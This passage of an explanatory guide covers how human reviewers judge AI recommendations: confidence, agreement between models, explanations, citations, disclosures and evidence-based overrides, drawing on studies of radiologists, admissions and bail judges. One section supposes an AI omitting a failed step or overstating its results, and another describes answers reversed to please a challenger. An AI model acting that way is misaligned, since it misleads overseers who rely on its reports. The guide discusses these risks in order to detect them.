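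Participants also departed further from the AI's accusations when it was more confident. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who ignored the AI would end up furthest from its most extreme ratings. The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so the AI's very confident ratings were right no more often than its less confident ones. The experiment therefore shows that people resist accusations from an accurate AI, but it doesn't show how well they would use calibrated confidence.

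### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A reviewer can ask it ten times in separate conversations and count the results. (This is pointless with most classifiers, which give the same output for the same input every time.)

Suppose eight of a model's ten answers recommend approving a loan and two recommend refusing it. At least two of the answers must be wrong, which is a good reason to look at the case. The 80% agreement roughly measures how stable the answer is, not how likely approval is to be right. Even as a measure of stability it is imprecise, because eight out of ten is compatible with the model recommending approval anywhere from about 49% to 94% of the time in the long run.

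Ten identical answers from a model are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. If a bakery's loan file understates its sales, all ten answers start from the same wrong figure. Developers can also turn down the model's randomness, which makes the answers agree more without making them more accurate. A reviewer learns more by changing something that should make no difference, such as the order of the documents or whether the question asks about approving or refusing the loan. If the recommendation changes, it depended on something irrelevant.

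### Agreement among different models

A second model can catch an error that the first one makes every time, provided the second model doesn't make it too. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. The table compares the results when their errors are unrelated and when they often make the same error.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
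| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Disagreement between the models exposes nine out of ten of the first model's mistakes if their errors are unrelated, but only four out of ten if they share errors as often as in the last column. In that second case, an agreed answer is only a little safer than one model's answer. An organisation can find out which column it is closer to by running both models on cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong on the same case.

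Models may share errors because they were trained on the same texts or given the same faulty file. They can also agree because one was given the other's answer. A second model is more useful if it works from the original documents, without the first model's recommendation.

Qazi and colleagues tested a warning based on other models in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the ratings and traffic lights by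 averaging results from three language models of different families.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since half the recommendations were right, this difference also reflects any harm from false warnings. If the warnings helped only in the three cases where the researchers had planted errors, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points.

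The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light as one package, so it can't show how much the second models contributed. The errors were also easier for those models to catch than they would be in practice, because the researchers inserted them and there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar texts may be more likely to repeat it, which would produce a green light. To find out whether the warnings work, a hospital should test them on its AI's real mistakes.

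Models with similar accuracy can score most individuals differently. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to help a selective US university assess 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions cycle. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. One learned from a single earlier year of applications and the other from two. Their accuracy was similar, but when the researchers converted the predictions into scores from 1 to 10, the models scored 73.2% of applicants differently.

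For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see. When the models disagreed, the researchers could compare applicants whose higher score was shown with those whose lower score was shown. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The experiment can't rule out an effect that applicants would care about, so it offers only limited reassurance that their futures don't depend on whether the developers used one year of data or two. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, and the margin of error includes a rise to about 5%, which would mean a quarter more admissions.

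The officers also read recommendation letters and other materials that the models lacked, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. The officers may have barely used the score. That would protect applicants from arbitrary differences between models, but it would also prevent a better model from improving the decisions. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so Lee and colleagues could measure the score's influence but not whether it led to better choices.

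Officers never saw that the models disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a warning about it. Such a warning would need a threshold, because flagging every difference would cover almost three-quarters of applicants. Flagging only gaps of three points or more would cover about a fifth.

### Explanations

For a classifier, software can estimate how much each input affected the score by changing that input and recalculating. The resulting explanation may describe the model accurately even when an input is wrong. "Refused because of low sales" correctly explains what the model did with the bakery's file, even though the sales figure is missing a zero. Such an explanation is useful because it shows the reviewer which figure to check.

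A language model's explanation is generated text and may leave out what determined the answer. A reviewer can test a stated reason by removing it. If the model recommends refusing a loan "because of two late payments", the reviewer can delete the late payments from a copy of the file and run the model again on that copy. If the model still recommends refusal, the late payments weren't the deciding factor, and the reviewer needs to find out what was.

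An explanation can make a wrong answer easier to check, but it can also make it more convincing. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which explanations help. They re-analysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each case. As in the original analysis, a positive g means people and AI together did better than either alone.

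| Experiments | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations were associated with a clear loss when participants got no feedback and with a gain when they did, though the interval for the gain includes zero. The difference between the two effects was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

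Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, because someone who reads 30 persuasive explanations and never learns which answers were wrong cannot tell what a bad explanation looks like. In three studies with results for each trial, participants also learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

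These results are a correlation between studies. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly varied which participants received it. Studies with feedback may also have used different tasks, AIs or participants. For example, researchers can give instant feedback more easily on a picture of a bird than on a five-year business plan, and people may do better with bird pictures for other reasons. Berger and colleagues added each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to the analysis alongside feedback, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes those characteristics less likely to explain the results, but ten studies can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. A direct test would randomly assign participants doing the same task to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

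The form of an explanation also affects reviewers' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because radiologists can check each step against the scan, whereas a list of diagnoses gives them less to check.

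### Cited sources

A citation makes an answer easier to check, but it isn't a measure of confidence. Some systems search for documents before answering and link to what they found. A language model can also write a reference from patterns in its training data, in which case the document may not exist. Even a real document may not support the claim it is cited for.

The reviewer should open the source behind each claim that affects the decision and check that the relevant passage covers the whole claim. For example, an AI may cite a business's accounts to support the statement that it "has grown by 20% a year", when the accounts show growth of 20% in one year and none in the next two. A long list of sources may also contain only one piece of evidence. Four news articles that repeat the same company announcement are no more reliable than the announcement.

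Checking the citations can't reveal a document that the AI found and left out. For an important decision, the reviewer should also search for evidence against the recommendation, or ask to see everything the system retrieved.

### What an AI should disclose

A reviewer can't tell from a single confidence figure where an error might be. The table lists five disclosures that can indicate this, with examples from a recommendation to lend to a bakery.

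| Disclosure | Example | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The application gives monthly sales of 40,000, but the tax return implies 31,000 | Find out which figure is right |
| Missing inputs | The file has no bank statements for March to May | Ask for the statements |
| Assumptions | The forecast assumes that a second shop opens in June | Ask to see the lease |
| Failed steps | The search of the company register timed out | Repeat the search |
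| What would change the answer | The AI would recommend refusal if monthly sales were below 34,000 | Check sales before anything else |

The last disclosure helps the reviewer decide which of the others matter. The two sales figures fall on either side of the 34,000 tipping point, so the decision depends on which is right. If the tipping point were 25,000, the reviewer could approve the loan without resolving the conflict. Where possible, the reviewer should confirm the tipping point by running the model with different sales figures, because a language model's written explanation of what would change its answer may be wrong too.

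Developers have begun to write such duties into their rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the document's five values is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

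Two examples in the Spec apply to review. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets the user correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline waives the fee only for bereaved passengers, but the model must not invent a death in the family. It should report that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

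Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The models must not hide records of their actions from human auditors, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). They also must not hide their reasoning from the people who review them, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. If a model can't complete a task without breaking a rule, it has to fail the task. Microsoft also plans to test 15 kinds of behaviour. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that these include avoiding false reassurance and unsupported claims about causes.

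Both documents set out what the companies want their models to do, not what the models do now. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. Hardly anyone would defend inventing a death to save $150, for example. It's harder for a model to decide how much to disclose after reading 200 documents that contain 30 small inconsistencies. If it lists all 30, the reviewer may miss the one that matters, but if it lists only three, the reviewer depends on its selection. A good rule would be for the model to start with any that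 could change the recommendation and provide the rest on request.

### When the AI leaves problems out

An AI might not disclose a problem even when a rule requires it to. Suppose a lender's AI can't open a borrower's tax return and bases its recommendation on the application form alone. If it doesn't mention this, the reviewer may assume that it checked the form against the return.

An AI could also overstate what it achieved. Suppose the lender's best analyst has found a way to predict 100 more defaults a year, and the lender asks the AI to match this without showing it the analyst's method. If the AI's method predicts only 20 more but its write-up calls it a success, someone who reads only the write-up will think the work went better than it did.

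If an AI doesn't always disclose problems, a report with no disclosed problems is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose a step fails in 10% of cases. If the AI reports 80% of the failures, about 2% of the cases with no reported failure still contain one. If it reports only half, about 5% do. An organisation can measure the reporting rate by removing a file from some test cases and counting how often the AI reports it missing.

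The reviewer also needs a record that doesn't depend on the AI's summary. The software that runs the AI can log which files it opened, which searches returned an error and which calculations it ran. If the summary describes twelve monthly bank statements but the log shows that only nine files opened, the reviewer can spot the problem in seconds. For the same reason, a reviewer should take a test result from the test itself rather than from the AI's description.

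### Objections and overrides

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation can tell the AI why and ask it to reconsider. The reply is useful only if it depends on the evidence. Microsoft's code addresses flattery, where a chatbot changes its answer to please the user at the expense of accuracy, according to InfoCom. Under OpenAI's Spec, users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it, Infobae reports.

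Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the reviewer responds to every answer with "I think that's wrong" and no reason. If the AI reverses 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, it changes 27 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 6 wrong ones. Although the AI is twice as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, more than four out of five reversals make the answer worse, so a reviewer who treats a reversal as an admission of error will usually be misled.

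The AI can also be influenced before it gives its first answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list of diagnoses was far more likely to include all of a clinician's suggestions if it had received them first. To get an independent answer, the reviewer can start a new conversation and ask a neutral question, such as "What were the monthly sales?" instead of "Aren't these sales too low?"

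An organisation can test for both kinds of mistake with cases whose answers it already knows. In some, the tester objects to a right answer without offering new evidence, and the AI should keep its answer and point to the facts that support it. In others, the tester supplies a document that proves the answer wrong, and the AI should change it. Running only one test would be misleading, because an AI that never changed its answer would pass the first and one that changed it whenever challenged would pass the second.

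A reviewer who overrides a recommendation, rather than just objecting to it, is making the decision, and an AI can carry out that decision without agreeing with it. If a loan officer approves a loan that the AI recommended refusing, the AI should process the approval and leave its original assessment in the file. If it rewrote the assessment to match, the organisation would lose the record it needs to find out later who was right.

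OpenAI's Spec takes a similar approach. The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" (quoted by Mowshowitz) as a decision. It should also support human correction and shutdown, and state any disagreement openly. Microsoft's models must also accept attempts to interrupt, correct or stop them.

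Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's code puts the instructions of the organisation that operates the model ahead of an individual user's. If an organisation wants its loan officers to be able to override the AI, it has to give them that power when it sets up the system. Otherwise, the model may correctly refuse their overrides.

When a user stops an agent, someone also has to decide what to do about the actions it has already taken. One of Microsoft's planned tests covers a user who interrupts a file transfer. According to InfoCom, the agent should stop without reversing the completed part on its own. If 60 of 100 files have already moved, moving them back would be another action that nobody approved. The agent should report which files have moved and let the user decide what to do next.

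## Deciding whether to override

A reviewer who still has a reason to disagree with the recommendation after these checks must decide whether that reason is good enough to override it. In 1957 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked when people should use their heads instead of a formula. He answered that when the two disagree, people should overrule the formula if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

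### The broken leg and the reply to it

The broken leg example comes from Meehl's 1954 book. A formula based on facts such as age and academic field gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. His doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, and no sensible person would keep the 90% estimate.

If a formula predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to a film tonight, but he broke his leg today, a reviewer is right to override it. The 90% is based on professors of similar age and field, almost none of whom had broken a leg that day. The formula couldn't have included the injury, because too few professors break a leg on the day of a film for anyone to estimate the effect. The injury is also easy to confirm, and everyone agrees on what it means.

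Most reasons for an override are less clear. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl himself warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. Suppose that ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong because of a broken-leg fact, and that the model is right in 90% of the other cases. A reviewer who overrides those ten and 50 others that only look exceptional corrects 15 errors and introduces 45.

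*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that people who could try to improve on a model's output did worse than the model alone in the few contexts researchers had tested. In one experiment, participants judged which of two baseball players had won an award. They learned that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following that rule every time would have given 14 right answers, but participants averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often.

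These experiments are weak evidence about reviewers who know something important that the model lacks. In an intensive care study that Dawes and colleagues cite, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues propose adding the missing information to the model, and they note that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than such judgements did. But this only works for facts that are common enough to measure, so an override may still be justified when the fact is as rare as Meehl's broken leg.

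People see so many exceptions because, as Dawes and colleagues point out, it is easy to find something that seems to have caused an outcome once the outcome is known. A loan officer may remember a business that failed after its owner's divorce and forget the divorced owners whose businesses survived.

A fact can also be favourable without being exceptional. When the University of Oregon's psychology department began screening out applicants with low grades and test scores, Dawes secretly let through any who had some other strength. His colleagues rated none of them high enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was another applicant with a comparable strength and better scores.

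### Four questions to ask before an override

1. **What is the fact?** "The borrower's employer is closing" is a fact that someone can check. "Something feels wrong about this application" is a reason to look for one.
2. **Does the model lack it?** The fact may be missing from the list of inputs but still show up in them indirectly.
3. **How strongly does it bear on the outcome?** The reviewer needs to compare how common it is among cases that turn out badly and among cases that turn out well.
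4. **Does it change the decision?** A fact can be true, new and relevant, and still be too weak to move the case across the threshold.

Suppose a model estimates that a borrower has a 10% chance of default. The lender gains $2,000 if the borrower repays and loses $8,000 if the borrower defaults, so lending breaks even at a 20% chance of default. At 10%, the expected gain is $1,000, and the model recommends approval. The reviewer then learns that the borrower's employer is closing.

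The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance of default is odds of 1 to 9, and the 20% threshold is odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, the reviewer multiplies the odds by how many times as common the news is among defaulters as among borrowers who repay:

new odds = old odds × (share of defaulters with the news ÷ share of repayers with the news)

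If the news is six times as common among defaulters as among borrowers who repay, the odds of default become 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. The loan now has an expected loss of $2,000, so the reviewer should override the recommendation.

But the comparison has to be among borrowers with the same score, because the score may already reflect part of the news. The employer may have cut wages for months before announcing the closure, and the model may have raised its estimate of the borrower's risk because of the smaller deposits into their account. The table shows two possibilities for 1,000 borrowers whom the model scored at 10%, of whom 100 will default.

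| | Model has no trace of the news | Model already reflects most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters with the news | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Repayers with the news | 18 of 900 | 72 of 900 |
| Ratio of the two shares | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance of default, given the news | 40% | 14% |
| Expected result of lending | −$2,000 | +$571 |
| Decision | Override | Accept |

In this example, the news changes the decision only if the ratio is above 2.25. The further the model's estimate is from the threshold, the stronger the news has to be. The ratio would have to be above 12 if the model had put the chance of default at 2%, but only above 1.4 at 15%.

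Reviewers will rarely know the ratio exactly, but they often don't need to. If a reviewer believes it is between 4 and 10, the chance of default is between 31% and 53%, and the decision is the same across that range. If the range is 1.5 to 4, the decision depends on where in the range the ratio falls, which is a reason to find out more.

An organisation with enough past loans can estimate the ratio by comparing borrowers who had the same score. Otherwise, the reviewer can ask what traces the fact would have left in the data, and when. For example, if the employer announced a closure yesterday that nobody expected, it can't have affected last month's bank records.

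### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly rest on the same facts. Suppose the model would have put the borrower's odds of default at 1 to 36 without the wage cuts, and the cuts raised them fourfold, to 1 to 9. If the closure raises the odds sixfold in all, the reviewer has only a factor of 1.5 left to apply, which brings the probability of default to 14%. A reviewer who multiplies by the full six counts the factor of four twice, arrives at 40%, and refuses a loan that is worth making.

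Agreement between a reviewer and an AI can look like strong confirmation even when both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. When one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. When both do, it is 83.1% if their evidence is independent. If both reacted to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag might add nothing, and the chance would still be 6.5%.

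Amin and colleagues also work out when double counting does more harm than the AI's advice does good. In their model, the AI and the reviewer each have a number of equally informative clues about some quantity, such as a shop's future sales. Some clues are the same, but the reviewer treats all the AI's clues as new. The average squared error is then

error = 1 ÷ T + 2S ÷ T²

where S is the number of shared clues. T is the total that the reviewer believes they have: their own clues, the AI's, and what they know about such shops in general. The error is measured relative to that of a single clue.

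Suppose that the reviewer has ten clues, the general knowledge is worth another ten, and the AI has five.

| The AI's five clues | Reviewer alone | Reviewer who counts shared clues once | Reviewer who counts them twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shared, 4 new | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| 4 shared, 1 new | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.053 |

Double counting does little harm when most of the AI's clues are new to the reviewer. But when the reviewer already has four of the AI's five clues, the reviewer does worse with the AI than without it, even though the fifth clue is useful.

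In this model, the advice always helps if less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the reviewer's. With more overlap, it helps only if the AI is strong enough. At 80% overlap, the AI in the example would need more than 12 clues to help, and with that many it would do better alone. The model isolates the effect of double counting by assuming that reviewers know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. Real reviewers can also make other mistakes.

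### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for these mistakes in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays of past patients and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

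The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates raised the area under the curve from the AI's 0.85 to 0.88. But seeing the AI's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

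Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two mistakes best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen on the same X-ray. The first mistake can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who makes only that mistake adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, so the AI changes a decision only when it should. The second mistake counts the same evidence twice, which can push the estimate past the right answer or away from it.

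The accuracy figures depend on the specialists' opinion, which can be wrong, and on an image classifier from 2019. A newer AI would change the figures, but radiologists would still need to learn how to combine its reading of an X-ray with their own. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn this, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

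In a later study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people respond too little to AI, more because they overrate their own information than because they distrust the AI. Showing reviewers how often they themselves are wrong may therefore help more than giving them further evidence that the AI is accurate.

Whether to override depends partly on why the reviewer disagrees with the AI. A radiologist who rejects the AI's prediction because of a blood test has information the AI lacks, while one who rejects it because the X-ray looks different to them is reinterpreting evidence the AI has already used. The second radiologist may still be right, just as people were better than the AI at classifying birds in the experiment from the first section. But without new information, the case for overriding depends on whether the radiologist has a record of reading such X-rays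 better than the AI.

### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Reviewers who don't separate new facts from their general impression may settle on a number between their own estimate and the algorithm's. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naive advice weighting, in which people give the algorithm about the same weight in every case, whether or not they have information it lacks.

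Suppose a shop manager always weights the algorithm's sales forecast at 70% and their own at 30%. The algorithm predicts sales of 100 each for notebooks and pens, and the manager predicts 140 each. The manager knows that a school has just ordered 40 more notebooks than usual, which the algorithm has no record of. For the pens, the manager only has a feeling that sales will be good.

| Product | Manager's reason | Weighted average | Forecast that uses only the new fact |
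|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks | School order for 40 | 112 | 140 |
| Pens | None | 112 | 100 |

The average is 28 too low for the notebooks and, if the algorithm is right about the pens, 12 too high for them. The manager follows the algorithm too closely when they have private information and not closely enough when they have none.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in online experiments in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which facts the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. In a third, the researchers taught participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only based on their private information,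 which cut the error by 34%.

The remedy is therefore to start from the algorithm's number and change it only by the estimated effect of facts the algorithm lacks. This is harder outside an experiment, where reviewers may not know what the algorithm already accounts for and where one fact can affect several others. For example, the school's order may replace notebooks that its pupils would have bought in the shop anyway.

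Averaging the model's and the manager's forecasts with fixed weights can still beat either forecast alone when nobody can tell in which cases the manager has information the model lacks. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1990 study of business forecasts by Blattberg and Hoch, who recommended "50% model and 50% manager". The managers in that study had more information than the models. An even split includes some of that information in every forecast, along with some of the managers' errors, but a manager who can identify the new information does not need to average the forecasts.

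### Disagreeing about the threshold

A reviewer can accept the model's prediction and still disagree with the decision. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of diagnosis, a radiologist recommends follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. Two radiologists who agree on a 15% chance of disease can therefore make opposite recommendations. One who considers a missed disease nine times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up has a probability threshold of 10% and recommends follow-up, while one who considers it only four times as bad has a threshold of 20% and does not.

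More facts about the patient won't settle this. Nor will more facts about an applicant help if a loan officer thinks a default really costs $12,000 because the lender's figure leaves out the cost of collecting debts. The higher figure would lower the threshold for refusing a loan from 20% to 14% for every loan of this kind. If only this officer uses the lower threshold, whether someone with a 17% chance of default gets a loan will depend on who handles the application.

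The officer should take the argument to whoever sets the threshold. The lender can then correct all the affected decisions at once if the argument is right, and the officer won't have spent a year refusing good loans if it is wrong. Value judgements, such as how much risk to accept to support new businesses, also belong with someone accountable for the policy.

Sometimes a case has different costs from the others. Suppose the model puts a borrower's chance of default at 25% and recommends refusal, but a relative has guaranteed half of any loss. A default would then cost the lender $4,000, which raises the threshold to 33%. The loan now has an expected gain of $500, and the officer can approve it without disputing the model's estimate. The guarantee has to pass the same four questions as any other fact about the loan.

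The reviewer can tell the two situations apart by asking how many other decisions would have to change for the same reason. If a reviewer overrides 30 loans in a month because the model ignores guarantees, the lender should add guarantees to the model. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding any factor that clinicians consider important, including their overall impression of a person, because the organisation can then measure whether the factor predicts anything.

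### Adjusting, waiting, asking and passing the case on

A reviewer can often adjust a recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it. If the recommendation is a number, the reviewer can change it by the effect of the new fact, as with the notebooks. Adjusting a yes-or-no decision takes more care. Lending half as much to the borrower whose employer is closing would halve both the possible gain and the possible loss. If the chance of default stays at 40%, the expected loss falls from $2,000 to $1,000, but the loan is still a bad one. With collateral that limits the loss to $2,500, the full loan would have an expected gain of $200.

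The reviewer can also **collect one more fact**. Suppose that half of the borrowers in this position have already found a new job and have a 10% chance of default, while the other half have a 70% chance. If the lender doesn't ask which group a borrower is in, it should refuse them all and earn nothing. If it asks, it can lend to those with a job at an expected gain of $1,000 each, so asking is worth $500 per borrower on average, well above the $40 cost of a phone call. But if borrowers with a new job still had a 30% chance of default, the lender would refuse them too, and the call wouldn't be worthwhile because it couldn't change the decision.

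Delaying the decision can be better if the missing fact will arrive by itself, for instance when a court will rule next week on whether the employer can stay open. But a patient's condition may get worse while the doctor waits, and if three in ten applicants would go elsewhere in the meantime, an expected gain of $500 falls to $350. The reviewer should set a date and decide in advance what will happen if the fact hasn't arrived by then, because an open-ended delay can become a refusal that nobody has to justify.

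Finally, the reviewer can **refer the case to a supervisor**. This makes sense if the decision exceeds the reviewer's authority, if the policy itself seems unlawful or harmful, or if a mistake would be severe and irreversible. The reviewer should include the new fact, its source and why it might change the decision, because a supervisor who is only asked to look again will probably review the same information. If the fact suggests a fault in the system, such as the missing family histories in Allegheny County, the people who maintain the model also need to know, because overriding one family's score doesn't correct the others.

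## How experts' overrides have turned out

Experts often override recommendations, though a reviewer who applied the four questions strictly would seldom do so. Researchers have compared the results of overrides by judges, shop merchants, hiring managers and sales forecasters with what the recommendations would have produced. The overrides ranged from clearly harmful to clearly useful, sometimes within the same company.

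### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free until the case ends. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new offence.

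An algorithm scored both risks from 1 to 6, using facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for everyone with the highest score for new offences, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The judge received a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any concerns from the court's pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

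The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The algorithm recommended release far more often, so the two kinds of override were about equally common.

The misconduct rate among the defendants a judge releases partly depends on how many the judge releases, so it doesn't show by itself how good these overrides were. A judge who releases only the safest-looking defendants will usually see less misconduct than one who releases nearly everyone, even if the second judge is better at telling who is a risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared that group's misconduct rate with the rate for the 70% with the lowest algorithm scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but is stricter or more lenient will match the algorithm's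 rate exactly, so any difference comes from which defendants the judge chose to release.

The table shows two invented judges who each handle 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 700 | 900 |
| Misconduct among those released | 12% | 14% |
| Misconduct if the algorithm had released the same number | 10% | 15% |
| Effect of the judge's choices | 2 points worse | 1 point better |

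Judge A has the lower misconduct rate, but Judge B is the better predictor.

The comparison requires an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem discussed in a later section. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so the researchers could use the results of very lenient judges, who released almost everyone, to estimate how defendants with similar scores behave when free.

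Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, or about 300 extra offences a year. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random.

The average loss is the most certain of these results, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 3.4 points. The comparison with random choice is much less certain, since the true share of judges who did worse than chance could be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. One of the study's strangest findings is also uncertain. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the estimated rate if judges had released everybody is only 14.7%. This would imply that the defendants judges jailed were less likely to commit misconduct, on average, than those they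 released. But the margin of error on the 14.7% estimate runs from about 12.7% to 16.7%, so this may not be true.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new offences or only violent ones, so a focus on one kind of misconduct doesn't seem to explain the judges' performance. The weaker judges also didn't seem to give up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

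This evidence comes from one city with a simple scoring system. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI and judges. They conclude that comparisons between people and algorithms have given mixed results, and that there is still little evidence on when judges' overrides help.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what separated good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with the rest. Misconduct was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's rate in the weaker group and 1.5 points below it in the stronger one.

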